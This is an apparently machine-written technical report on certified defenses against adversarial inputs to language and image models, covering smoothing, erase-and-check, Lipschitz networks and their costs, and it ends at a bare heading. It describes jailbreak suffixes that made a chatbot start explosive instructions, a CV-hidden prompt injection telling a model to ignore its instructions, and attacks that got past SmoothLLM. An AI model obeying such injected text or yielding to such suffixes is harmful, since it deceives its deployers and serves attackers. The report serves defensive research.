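# What provable defenses against altered inputs cost AI models, and who would pay for them

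## Provable defenses and the kinds of cost they carry

A provable defense mathematically guarantees that an AI model's decision on an input will stay the same however an attacker alters that input, as long as the alteration stays within a stated limit. Researchers developed the first such defenses for image classifiers in the late 2010s and later adapted them to chatbots and other products that run on large language models. These defenses have drawbacks, some of which affect honest users, because the defended system has to treat every input as possibly altered.

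*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that is asked for instructions on making an explosive device from household materials. The chatbot refuses. The attacker then sends the same request with "hilt thou ordinary the our tly" added to the end, and the chatbot begins a step-by-step answer. To a human reader, the request is as harmful as before. Attackers don't have to write such strings themselves, because a search algorithm can generate an unlimited number of them, and a single string may work on several requests and several models.

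### What attackers alter

Language models process text as tokens, chunks that are typically a word or a piece of a word. The string in the example adds a handful of them. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to change a model's decision, an idea older than chatbots. In image recognition, an alteration too faint for a person to see can make the model misclassify the picture. Changes to text don't have to be subtle. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a user who wants to get past a chatbot's safeguards does not care whether the added string looks odd, and the string can be longer than the request itself.

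Two common attacks on language models are jailbreaks and prompt injection. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user of a system tries to get around the restrictions on its output, as in the explosives case. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model was only supposed to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, and nothing in the model separates instructions from data. Security specialists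 call this indirect prompt injection when the attacker, like this candidate, has no access to the conversation and can only plant text where the model will come across it.

### Guarantees, and what they leave open

Most defenses against these attacks are empirical, meaning their strength is known only from the attacks people have tried against them. One example is a filter that rejects prompts containing improbable gibberish. It catches strings like the one above, but attackers responded with a method that generates natural-looking strings. NIST describes a long history of published defenses that stronger attacks later broke, including 13 that one team of researchers got around by tailoring an attack to each.

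A provable defense is meant to end that contest for a limited range of alterations. For a given input, it produces a certificate, a proof that no alteration up to a certain size changes the decision, whatever method the attacker uses. This size, called the radius, is usually a distance between two pictures for images and may be a number of added or changed tokens for text. The proof does not apply to larger alterations. A user who rewrites a whole request as a scene from a novel has probably changed far more tokens than any certificate covers.

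*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of provable defenses, distinguishes between robust and certifiable models. A model is robust at an input if sufficiently small changes to that input don't change the output, and certifiable if someone can establish this by computation on the deployed model. Neither property implies the other. Training on heavily distorted examples may produce a model that is very hard to fool, with no way to prove it. With a simple linear classifier, anyone can calculate exactly how far an input lies from the point where the decision flips, but that distance may be tiny.

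A certificate also does not show that the decision is right. If the model is confidently wrong about an input, the proof shows only that it stays wrong throughout the neighborhood. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the extreme example of a classifier that gives the same answer to everything. It gets a certificate on every input but is useless. They conclude that certificates do not yet amount to security.

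For this reason, researchers report two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that the system classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius or more. A correctly classified input whose certified radius is too small counts only toward clean accuracy. For systems that write text instead of choosing a class, the broader term is benign performance, which is how well the defended system handles unattacked inputs.

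### Four families of defense

Randomized smoothing is the best-known method, and it places few requirements on the model it protects, called the base model. The defender makes many copies of the input, alters each one at random, runs the base model on all of them and takes the majority answer. A small change by an attacker barely shifts the mix of random copies, so it cannot overturn a lopsided vote. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the radius, meaning the size of change the defense is certified to withstand. Raising the noise level, which is how strongly the defender alters each copy, can mask a larger attack but also obscures more of an honest user's input. Because the defender sees only a sample of the possible copies, the certificate holds with a chosen degree of confidence instead of absolutely, and higher confidence requires more copies.

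With images, the random alteration slightly shifts the value of each pixel. Text can't be shifted this way because there is nothing halfway between one token and the next, so *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides randomly chosen tokens from the model. *SMOOTHLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead changes random characters in copies of the prompt, has the chatbot answer each copy, classifies each answer as a jailbreak or not, and returns one of the answers from the majority. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a related method. Like SMOOTHLLM, it needs no access to the model's internals, so a company could wrap it around a closed commercial model.

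Some guarantees in this family are narrower than they sound. The one for SmoothLLM assumes that an attack string fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that real attacks rarely fail so abruptly and instead become gradually less successful as more characters change. It makes the weaker assumption that the altered string fails with at least a stated probability. Neither version covers an attack string that withstands changes better than assumed. Anyone who sees the word "certificate" in a product description should ask whether it covers every alteration within the radius or only the attacks that fit the designers' assumption.

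Erase-and-check, the method of Kumar and colleagues, is the easiest to follow. It uses a detector, a separate model that decides whether a request is harmful. To protect against strings of up to 20 tokens added to the end of a prompt, the method runs the detector on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to its last 20. If the detector flags any version, the system treats the prompt as harmful. If an attacker has appended 20 tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the system is guaranteed to catch the altered prompt whenever the detector flags the original. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the detector misses in their original form.

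That procedure takes 21 checks. Ruling out an attacker who can scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt takes many more, because the defender must try every combination of deletions. For a prompt of 100 tokens and at most three scattered additions, that comes to 166,751 checks.

Lipschitz networks build the guarantee into the model itself. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change for a given change in its input. Designers who build every layer to keep this constant low can calculate, directly from the model's scores, a radius within which no alteration can change the answer. If the winning class leads the runner-up by a wide margin, a small alteration cannot change the scores enough to close the gap. One run of the model gives both the answer and the certificate, with no copies or voting. However, attention layers, the central component of the transformer networks behind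 today's language models, have no such constant in their standard form. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

Formal verification tries to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a finished network's decision. Verification alone does not make the network harder to fool. One common technique replaces each pixel value with a small range around it and pushes these ranges through the network layer by layer to see which outputs remain possible. If all of those outputs give the same class, the decision is safe for the entire range. An exact answer is out of reach for all but small networks, so practical verifiers use looser bounds and sometimes return "unknown" for an input that is safe. The looseness builds up from layer to layer, so developers usually have to train a network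 specially for tight bounds and choose components that suit the verifier.

### Four costs and who meets them first

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, sort the side effects of jailbreak defenses into lost task performance, refusals of legitimate requests, and extra computation. These categories apply to defenses of all kinds, but to fit provable ones they need a fourth, for restrictions on how people can build and use the system. Robey and colleagues had such restrictions in mind when they required any defense to avoid retraining and work with both open and closed models. Who bears each cost depends on how the work is divided between the provider, which develops the model and offers it to others, and the deployer, which builds it into a product or uses it in its own work. Sometimes one company does both.

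Provable defenses make a model's answers worse, and users are affected first. A smoothed model works from damaged copies of what the user sent, and a network with bounded sensitivity is less able to draw fine distinctions. The loss is hard for users to notice, since someone who gets a slightly poorer summary has no summary from an undefended model to compare it with. The deployer learns of it later, if at all, through complaints or lost business.

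False refusals, legitimate requests that the defended system declines, also affect the user, who at least knows that something went wrong. Erase-and-check can produce them because its guarantee depends on blocking a prompt if the detector flags even one shortened version. For example, cutting about five tokens from the end of "How do I kill a process on my laptop?" leaves "How do I kill a", which an overly sensitive detector might flag. Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent this by training one of their detectors on shortened versions of safe prompts. Their certificate guarantees that harmful requests stay flagged but not that harmless ones get through, so the defender has to measure how often they do.

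Whoever runs the defense pays for the computation. If the provider builds smoothing into its own service, it runs the extra copies on its own processors, whether or not it can pass the expense on in its prices. A deployer that wraps the defense around a model it rents by the token is billed for every copy. Any delay falls on the user. Microsoft warns developers in its documentation that generating several outputs for one request can greatly lengthen the wait. Smoothing's copies do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel on enough hardware, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the amount of computation.

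Design restrictions affect both the provider and the deployer. Only the provider can rebuild a model around bounded layers or retrain it for a verifier, so that burden falls on the provider first. The deployer faces limits on features, most plainly streaming. Chatbots commonly show text as they generate it, which lets people start reading almost at once, though the full answer arrives no sooner. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that checks inputs and outputs, explains that the toolkit by default holds back the answer until every check is complete. A developer can switch on streaming instead, but the user may then see unsafe text before the checks catch it. A defense that votes over finished answers, as SmoothLLM does, has to hold back the answer. Erase-and-check examines only the prompt, so it delays the first word and then lets the rest stream.

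None of these four costs falls first on the people a successful attack would injure. In the explosives case, the attacker is the user, and the people who would be harmed without a defense are strangers who have no contract with anyone involved. In the CV example of prompt injection, the victim is the recruiter, who is either the deployer's customer or the deployer itself and so has every reason to want protection. A company deciding whether to pay for a provable defense may therefore lose money from the second kind of harm but hardly any from the first, unless a law or a court makes the company pay for it.

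The practical decision is whether to install a provable defense in a particular system or, for a regulator or a large customer, whether to demand one from somebody else. The guarantee comes first, because a defense is not worth pricing if real attackers can easily exceed its radius. The next questions are how much performance the defense loses on honest inputs, which is easiest to measure in classification and harder in free-form answers, and whether protecting only the harmful-request detector is enough. Then the decision depends on what the computation costs, how the losses and computing costs change as models grow, and what the same money would buy in safeguards that companies already use. These figures are needed to judge whether a provider would adopt the defense voluntarily, whether any regulation requires it to, and when the prospect of paying damages would change its mind.

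## Choosing a guarantee and checking that it holds

Every certificate comes from a formula, and anyone can work out from it how large an alteration the certificate covers and what assumptions it depends on. Most smoothing certificates use the same reasoning. The defender knows how the base model votes on random copies of one input, but not how it would vote on copies of a slightly different one. The defender therefore imagines a model that matches the known votes and is otherwise as easy to fool as possible. The radius is the size of the smallest alteration that could overturn this imaginary model's majority, and it holds for the real model because the real model cannot be easier to fool.

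Such a certificate also applies when the picture a system receives has already been altered. If the system certifies its decision within a radius of 1, it would have made the same decision on the original picture, provided the original is less than 1 away from the altered one.

### Gaussian smoothing for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard formula for images. The defender adds a random number to every pixel value of every copy, drawing the numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on zero. The radius R is then

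R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

σ (sigma) is the noise level, measured as the standard deviation of the random numbers. pA is the probability that the base model gives the winning class for a random copy, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the center. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 because 99% of the area under the curve lies below that point. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.5) is zero. R is a straight-line distance between two pictures, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

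Suppose the noise level is 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and the model gives the winning class for 99% of copies and the runner-up for 1%. The radius is then 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. According to Cohen and colleagues, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

The proof is short when there are only two classes. An alteration of length d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d, which is d/σ standard deviations. The worst possible model divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to this movement, placed so that a share pA of the original cloud falls on the winning side. After the move, a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) remains on that side, where Φ turns a position on the curve back into a probability. In the example, an alteration of length 1 cuts the winning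 share from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority. The share falls to half at length 1.16 and to 25% at 1.5.

Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the model. Any alteration longer than R would fool some model with the same votes. A buyer can use this as a simple check, because anyone who claims a larger radius from the same votes and noise must have either used extra information about the model or made a mistake.

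The formula also quantifies the trade-off between noise and performance. With the noise level at 0.5, a 90% vote gives a radius of 0.64 and a 60% vote gives only 0.13. A large radius needs both heavy noise and a nearly unanimous vote, but heavy noise makes votes less unanimous.

The defender can only estimate pA from a sample of copies, so they use a cautious lower bound in the formula. The chosen confidence usually applies to each input separately, so a system that issues a million certificates at 99.9% confidence may get up to about a thousand of them wrong.

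### Masking for text

A certificate for text covers a number of altered tokens rather than a distance. Levine and Feizi (2019) developed the idea for pictures in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. They hid randomly chosen pixels completely, so a certificate can cover a number of altered pixels however much the attacker changes each one. Their median certificate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, covered 16 pixels, compared with 1 for a method from about the same time that added random noise. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) derived the corresponding formula for a system that hides tokens independently of one another in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*.

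Suppose the defender masks each token with probability β (beta) and the attacker has replaced d tokens. The chance that a copy hides all d of them is β multiplied by itself d times, or β^d. Such a copy looks exactly like a copy of the original prompt with the same tokens masked, so the model must treat both alike. Every other copy shows the model at least one of the attacker's tokens. In the worst case, the model would have voted correctly on all those copies of the original and now votes wrongly on all of them. They make up a share of 1 − β^d, so that is the most the score can fall:

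score after the attack ≥ score before the attack − (1 − β^d)

If the system decides by majority, the score after the attack has to stay above one half. Even if the vote was unanimous before the attack, this requires β^d to be more than one half, which sets the minimum share of tokens for the defender to mask.

| Altered tokens to cover | Smallest share of tokens to mask | Tokens left visible in a 100-token prompt |
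|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 79% | 21 |
| 6 | 89% | 11 |
| 20 | 97% | 3 |

These figures are the most favorable because they assume that every copy votes correctly. If only 95% do, covering 6 tokens requires a masking rate of about 90.5%.

This is why the guarantee lowers performance. To cover six altered tokens, the system has to decide from about a ninth of what the user wrote. To cover 20, it has to mask 97% of the tokens. The harmful requests in AdvBench, a test collection that many of these studies use, average about 16 tokens, and at that length more than half of the masked copies would be blank. Those blank copies would be the majority in the vote, so every 16-token prompt would get the same decision, whatever it said.

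Short requests are much harder to protect. Chen and colleagues define a critical set as the smallest group of tokens whose removal makes a request no longer recognizably harmful. It averaged about three tokens in the 50 AdvBench requests they annotated. Masking sometimes hides the whole set by chance. If the model classifies those copies as harmless, the score before any attack is at most 1 − β^K, where β is the masking rate and K is the number of tokens in the set. A majority vote can then protect against d altered tokens only if β^d − β^K exceeds one half. No masking rate achieves this for even a single altered token unless the critical set has at least five tokens, and covering six altered tokens takes a set of at least 27. A majority vote over masked copies therefore can't protect a typical short request unless the model also flags copies with nothing harmful left in them, in which case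 it will flag harmless prompts too. Designers of harmful-request detectors can avoid part of the problem by setting the threshold for action far below half of the votes.

Another limit, which applies with or without smoothing, is that a larger radius is not always better. If replacing three tokens makes a harmful request harmless, a certificate that covers three replaced tokens would force the system to treat the harmless version as harmful.

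Some designs replace tokens with random ones from the model's vocabulary instead of masking them. Chen and colleagues proved that, for the same votes and noise level, this gives a radius at least as large as masking does, provided the noise is below a limit that practical settings rarely reach. But the advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows, and with the tens of thousands of tokens in a modern vocabulary it is tiny unless the vote is nearly unanimous.

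Both versions count replaced tokens, but a string added to the end of a prompt lengthens the text without replacing any. To imitate attacks that add such strings, Chen and colleagues added 20 repetitions of a padding string to each prompt and certified replacements in everything after the first ten tokens. They point out that the resulting radius is not the length of an arbitrary suffix that the system can withstand.

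### Certificates that do not need a majority

Erase-and-check, which runs a detector on shortened versions of a prompt, covers added strings. Kumar and colleagues guarantee that when an attacker adds a string up to a chosen length, erase-and-check flags at least as large a share of harmful requests as the detector flags without an attack. With Llama 2 as the detector, they measured that share as 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, so the certified figure is also 92%. They needed no attacked prompts to calculate it, and it stays the same when the chosen length is increased.

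Erase-and-check achieves these figures because it labels a prompt harmful if even one shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over the same shortened versions. When up to 20 tokens are erased, the majority vote can certify protection against an added string of at most 10 tokens, and usually fewer, because a harmful request often stops looking harmful once it loses its last few words, so few of its versions get flagged.

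However, each additional check can raise the rate of false refusals. If each of the 21 checks for a 20-token suffix had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless prompt, the system would refuse 19% of harmless prompts. The actual figure should be lower, because checks on nearly identical texts tend to make the same mistakes. Protecting against a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 1,800 checks.

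The guarantee has two restrictions that are easy to miss. It covers only additions, because erasing text cannot restore a word of the request that the attacker has replaced. It also doesn't cover safe prompts. Kumar and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody has much to gain from making a safe prompt look harmful, but the gap matters when a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV. The original CV is harmless, so the detector has no harmful original to find and the certificate does not apply. The recruiter needs a different guarantee, that the hidden instruction does not change the candidate's score.

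For Lipschitz networks, as Brau and colleagues explain, the radius in straight-line distance is

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

L is the network's Lipschitz constant. The square root of 2 is there because an alteration can lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. If the scores are 3.2 and 1.8, the most efficient way to close the gap of 1.4 is to move each score by 0.7, which moves the pair a distance of about 0.99. If L is 1, the input has to move at least that far, so the radius is 0.99. The result is exact, so it carries no confidence level.

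L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers is easy but usually greatly overestimates it. In a network of ten layers that could each double a change, the product would be 1,024, and the radius in the example would shrink to about 0.001. Designers therefore hold every layer's constant to 1 from the start.

Gaussian smoothing gives any model a known constant. Φ⁻¹ converts the vote share to a position on the bell curve, and that position can't change faster than 1/σ per unit of distance, where σ is the noise level. With a noise level of 0.5, it can change by at most 2 per unit, so a position of 2.33 takes a distance of at least 1.16 to fall to zero, the same radius as before. The practical choice is between building the constant into the network and getting it by running the model repeatedly.

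All these formulas certify either a choice among fixed options or a score that stays above a threshold, and a chatbot's written answer is neither. Chen and colleagues describe three things a defender can certify instead. The first is a detector that labels the prompt, as they did in their own experiments. The second is that the answer won't begin with "sure", but this helps only against attacks that try to make it begin that way. The third is a judge's label of each answer as safe or unsafe. They consider this last option the most general but expect useful certificates to be difficult to obtain in practice.

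### Guarantees that depend on how attacks behave

Anyone can check whether an altered input falls within the limits of the certificates described so far by comparing it with the original, for example by counting the tokens an attacker replaced. The guarantees of SmoothLLM and similar defenses depend instead on how random changes affect attack strings, which nobody can check for an attack that doesn't exist yet.

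Robey and colleagues call an attack string "k-unstable" if it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Under this assumption, they calculate the probability α (alpha) that a randomly changed copy of the prompt will be harmless, and from α the probability that at least half of the copies will be. In one of their settings, a prompt of 168 characters contains an attack string of 95, and the system changes 10% of all characters. On average, about nine of the 16 changes land in the attack string. A string that breaks after five changes would fail in nearly every copy. One that breaks after 12 would fail in only about one copy in ten, so the attacker would win almost every vote.

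The formula is correct, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification. But k is a property of the adversarial string, which the attacker chooses.

The weaker assumption in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* is that an attack still works in at most a share ε (epsilon) of cases once at least k of its characters are changed. The paper's estimates come from tests on two models with 7 billion parameters. For one common attack on Llama 2, the fitted success rate starts at about 30% and falls quickly as more characters change, but levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero. In the paper's worked example, an organization wants to stop at least 95% of such attacks and accepts an ε of 5%. The fitted rate falls below 5% at six changed characters, and ten copies are then enough to meet the 95% target.

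This calculation is more realistic, but its main input is a measurement of known attacks. The paper acknowledges that the fitted curve may not carry over to other models and attacks, and it assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense. Under the definitions of provable and empirical defenses used here, the result is an empirical estimate in which only the voting step is proven.

Results from stronger attacks suggest that the distinction matters. Robey and colleagues reported that SmoothLLM cut the success of a standard automated attack to below 1%, and that a version adapted to the defense did no better. Chen and colleagues later built a stronger attack that searches through the complete defended system. In a test on 50 harmful requests, it got past SmoothLLM in 32% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. They counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, which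 probably includes some confused but harmless answers. Even so, they think the defense's remaining strength is overstated, because randomness makes attack strings harder to find but doesn't prove that none exist. For comparison, they also worked out a certificate for random character changes that holds without any assumption about the attack, but it covers only a handful of characters.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* presents a theorem for this whole group of defenses. The method disturbs each copy, repairs it with a rewriting step, and refuses the request if at least half of the answers are refusals. To refuse an attack with probability 1 − ε, using N copies, the theorem asks for a single-copy refusal rate of at least

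1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ε is now the acceptable chance that the vote fails. For 95% assurance with ten copies, this comes to about 0.89. With two copies it comes to 1.37, which no refusal rate can reach, so the theorem can never give 95% assurance for two copies. It takes at least six. The paper nevertheless recommends a light setting with two copies, on the strength of tests in which known attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Those tests may be perfectly sound, but the theorem does not support them.

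The bound is loose and lower refusal rates can suffice, although the paper calls the bound tight and the rate a requirement. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that is safe to use but often loose. Direct calculation shows that ten copies reach 95% assurance with a single-copy refusal rate of about 0.70. Two copies reach it at 0.78, because a tie counts as a refusal. A deployer who relied on the theorem would pay for more copies than necessary.

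The bigger problem is again where the refusal rate comes from. Voting strengthens whichever side already has the majority. If an attacker finds a prompt that the model refuses in only 40% of copies, voting over ten copies will stop it 37% of the time, and voting over 100 copies only about 3% of the time. The paper tries to justify the refusal rate by assuming that it rises at least in proportion to the amount of disturbance, and calls the slope a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast something can change, so it doesn't guarantee that the refusal rate will rise at all.

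*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, also classes erase-and-check as conditional, since its guarantee requires the added text to sit in one place and stay within a certain length. That is true, but a buyer can decide in advance whether these limits fit the threat, because they describe the form of the text. For assumptions like SmoothLLM's, the audit suggests testing directly whether the attack's success changes with the amount of disturbance. It may hardly change for an attack that rephrases the whole request in ordinary language, because the meaning survives a few misspellings.

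### Auditing a claim

Certified Semantic Smoothing shows why a buyer should recalculate a certificate before relying on it. The method, from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hides random tokens of the user's text and leaves the system's instructions visible. The paper recommends keeping 70% of the user's tokens and reports a median radius of eight tokens at that setting. That radius is suspicious because the setting hides only 30% of the user's text, and the masking formula requires hiding more than half for a majority vote to cover even one altered token.

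The method keeps an exact number of tokens in each copy instead of masking each token independently, but the reasoning is the same. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that a copy misses every token the attacker altered. The theorem in the paper states that the decision is safe if

pA − pB > 1 − 2ρ

The proof printed below it arrives at something else. The copies that contain an altered token make up a share of 1 − ρ. In the worst case, the winning class loses that entire share and the runner-up gains it, so the lead can shrink by twice as much. The condition that follows is

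pA − pB > 2 − 2ρ

This does not give the inequality in the theorem, although the paper says it does. The two differ by 1, the largest lead a vote can have.

If one token is altered and each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, the chance that a copy misses the altered token is 0.3. The theorem's inequality then requires a lead of more than 0.4, so a vote of 80% to 20% would pass. The proof's inequality requires a lead of more than 1.4, which is impossible. Under the proof's inequality, no certificate is possible unless ρ is greater than one half.

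The paper contains a counterexample to its own theorem. To argue that its bound can't be improved, it describes a model that behaves normally until it sees a certain trigger token and then always gives the wrong class. At the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of tokens, 70% of the copies would contain the trigger, so the wrong class would win the vote even though the theorem had certified the decision. The correct radius at that setting is therefore zero for every prompt, however the model votes. At the paper's most cautious setting, which keeps 10% of tokens, the proof allows at most six altered tokens, but the paper reports a median of 28.

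The algorithm that calculates the radius also uses the faulty inequality, as does one of the two propositions that follow the theorem. The other proposition uses the version from the proof. Even the faulty inequality can't produce the reported radius. With 70% of tokens kept, the chance that a copy misses all eight altered tokens is less than 7 in 100,000. With the paper's 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote would fall just short of the lead required for a radius of eight.

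The text and the tables also disagree:

- The text gives SmoothLLM a certified accuracy of 4.2% and an average radius of 2.10 tokens. In the table, its certified accuracy is 62.1%, while 4.2 is the radius and 2.10 is the running time in seconds.
- For the new method, the text gives a certified accuracy of 94.1% where the table has 89.4%. The table lists 94.1% as the accuracy on harmless questions.
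- The text puts SmoothLLM's certified accuracy at 37.8% for one altered token. In the table that is the figure for three, and the one for a single token is 72.1%.
- The text speaks of 17 categories of harm, and the table has 20.
- Accuracy on harmless questions, with 70% of tokens kept, is 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another. The paper names the same test, a broad exam called MMLU, for both.

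Some of these look like mistakes in reading across a table row, and they would matter less if the theorem were sound. The last one affects something a deployer would want to know, which is whether the model has lost almost no accuracy or gets a third of the questions wrong. None of the paper's figures can be used as evidence of how well such a defense protects a model or how much it hurts the model's performance.

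## Measuring lost accuracy in classification tasks

A buyer cannot learn from a certificate, even a sound one, how many unaltered inputs the defended system gets wrong. The longest record of this loss of accuracy is in image classification, because each test picture has one correct label and researchers have reported results in the same format since 2019.

### Reading a table of certified accuracy

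Cohen and colleagues produced the results that later researchers use as a baseline. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on noisy pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and smoothed it at three noise levels. The table gives each system's certified accuracy, in percent, at several radii.

| Noise level | Radius 0 (clean accuracy) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
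| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Each row is one deployable system. The system with a noise level of 0.25 classifies 67 of every 100 unattacked pictures correctly and certifies 49 of them at a radius of 0.5. A ResNet-50 without smoothing gets about 76% right, so the three systems lose roughly 9, 19 and 32 percentage points of clean accuracy.

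A buyer can choose a noise level by reading down the column for the radius they need. For a radius of 0.5, the lightest noise is the best choice, since doubling it lowers clean accuracy by another 10 points and certifies no more pictures. For a radius of 2, only the heaviest noise works, and the system then misclassifies more than half of unaltered inputs.

The zeros result from the number of copies rather than the network. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, even a unanimous vote can't certify a radius above about 3.8 times the noise level. That limit is 0.95 in the top row and 1.9 in the middle row, so a summary table in the paper is wrong to pair a radius of 2 with a noise level of 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. The full results for that radius give a noise level of 1 and a clean accuracy of 44%. The test used only 500 pictures, so the margin of error is about four points either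 way.

Some of the loss comes from abstentions, which happen when the vote is too close for the system to answer. When Cohen and colleagues used only 100 copies to classify each picture, the system abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% for 10,000 copies. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 65%, because most of the abstentions were on pictures the system would have got wrong anyway. But an attacker can cause abstentions by altering an input just inside the radius to bring the vote close to a tie, so a deployer needs a plan for inputs that get no answer.

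Radii are hard to compare between pictures of different sizes. Cohen and colleagues showed that doubling a picture's height and width lets a model give the same answers with twice the noise and twice the radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. But the same visible alteration, spread over four times as many pixels, is also twice as large by the measure used for the radius, so the larger radius gives no extra protection against it.

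### Removing the noise before classifying

Cohen and colleagues had to train their network on noisy pictures, which a company that rents a finished model can't do. Smoothing works very badly without such training. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 smoothed this way had a clean accuracy of 12% and a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5.

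Salman and colleagues put a denoiser, a separate network that removes noise, in front of the classifier. The proof treats the two together as the base model, so a poor denoiser makes the votes less unanimous and the radius smaller but doesn't invalidate the certificate. They trained the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer as well as the picture's appearance. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose to 33%, with a clean accuracy of 60%. When they had no access to the classifier's internals, the figures were 31% and 56%. A network trained on noisy pictures still did better in the same comparison, at 52% and 70%. They also applied the method to commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

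Better denoisers soon came from image generation, where diffusion models learn to generate pictures by gradually removing noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier that labels 88.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly when undefended. Without retraining either, they reached a clean accuracy of 82.8% and certified 71.1% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. They removed all the noise in one step, which made the classifier more accurate than using the many small steps that generators normally take. They think this is because each extra step adds a little fresh noise, which destroys some information about the original picture.

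The rise from 49% to 71% since 2019 overstates what the denoiser contributed, because the classifier was also much stronger and had been trained on extra data. A fairer measure of lost accuracy is the drop from the same classifier's undefended accuracy, which is 5.8 points for the system certified at a radius of 0.5, 11.5 points at a radius of 1, and 28.6 points at a radius of 2 or 3. Even the smallest drop matters in practice, because it raises the error rate by about half, from 11.4% to 17.2%.

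*DensePure* (2022) improved on this using the same diffusion model and classifier. It denoises each noisy copy several times and takes a vote on the results. The table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent, for the best noise level at each radius.

| Radius | Network trained on noise (2019) | One-step diffusion denoiser (2022) | Repeated denoising with a vote (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
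| 0.5 | 67 / 49 | 82.8 / 71.1 | 84.0 / 77.8 |
| 1.0 | 57 / 37 | 77.1 / 54.3 | 80.2 / 67.0 |
| 2.0 | 44 / 19 | 60.0 / 29.5 | 67.8 / 42.2 |
| 3.0 | 44 / 12 | 60.0 / 13.1 | 67.8 / 25.8 |

Part of the difference between the last two columns comes from the test setup. When the DensePure researchers ran the one-step method themselves, it certified 74.0% at a radius of 0.5, so their method added 3.8 points rather than 6.7. At a radius of 3, the one-step method did barely better than the 2019 network and worse than the best specially trained network of the time, which certified 23.4%.

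Three papers from 2025 refine this design. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* uses the same 88.6% classifier and finds that taking five votes per noisy copy instead of one raises certified accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* addresses the remaining differences between denoised images and the clean images that classifiers learn from. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* keeps the diffusion denoiser but does not use the same noise level for every input.

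*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the most striking recent figures. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, its best version certifies 86.1% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. These radii measure the sum of all the changes in pixel values, not straight-line distance. Changing 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each is a straight-line distance of about 1 but a sum of about 31, far outside a radius of 3. The method also replaces the network with a linear approximation around each input, so a buyer should ask for proof that this approximation never overstates the radius.

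*LipNeXt* (2026) uses a Lipschitz network, which needs no noisy copies. The 2022 results are still a reasonable starting point for estimating the accuracy lost to smoothing on full-size photographs.

### Uneven losses between classes

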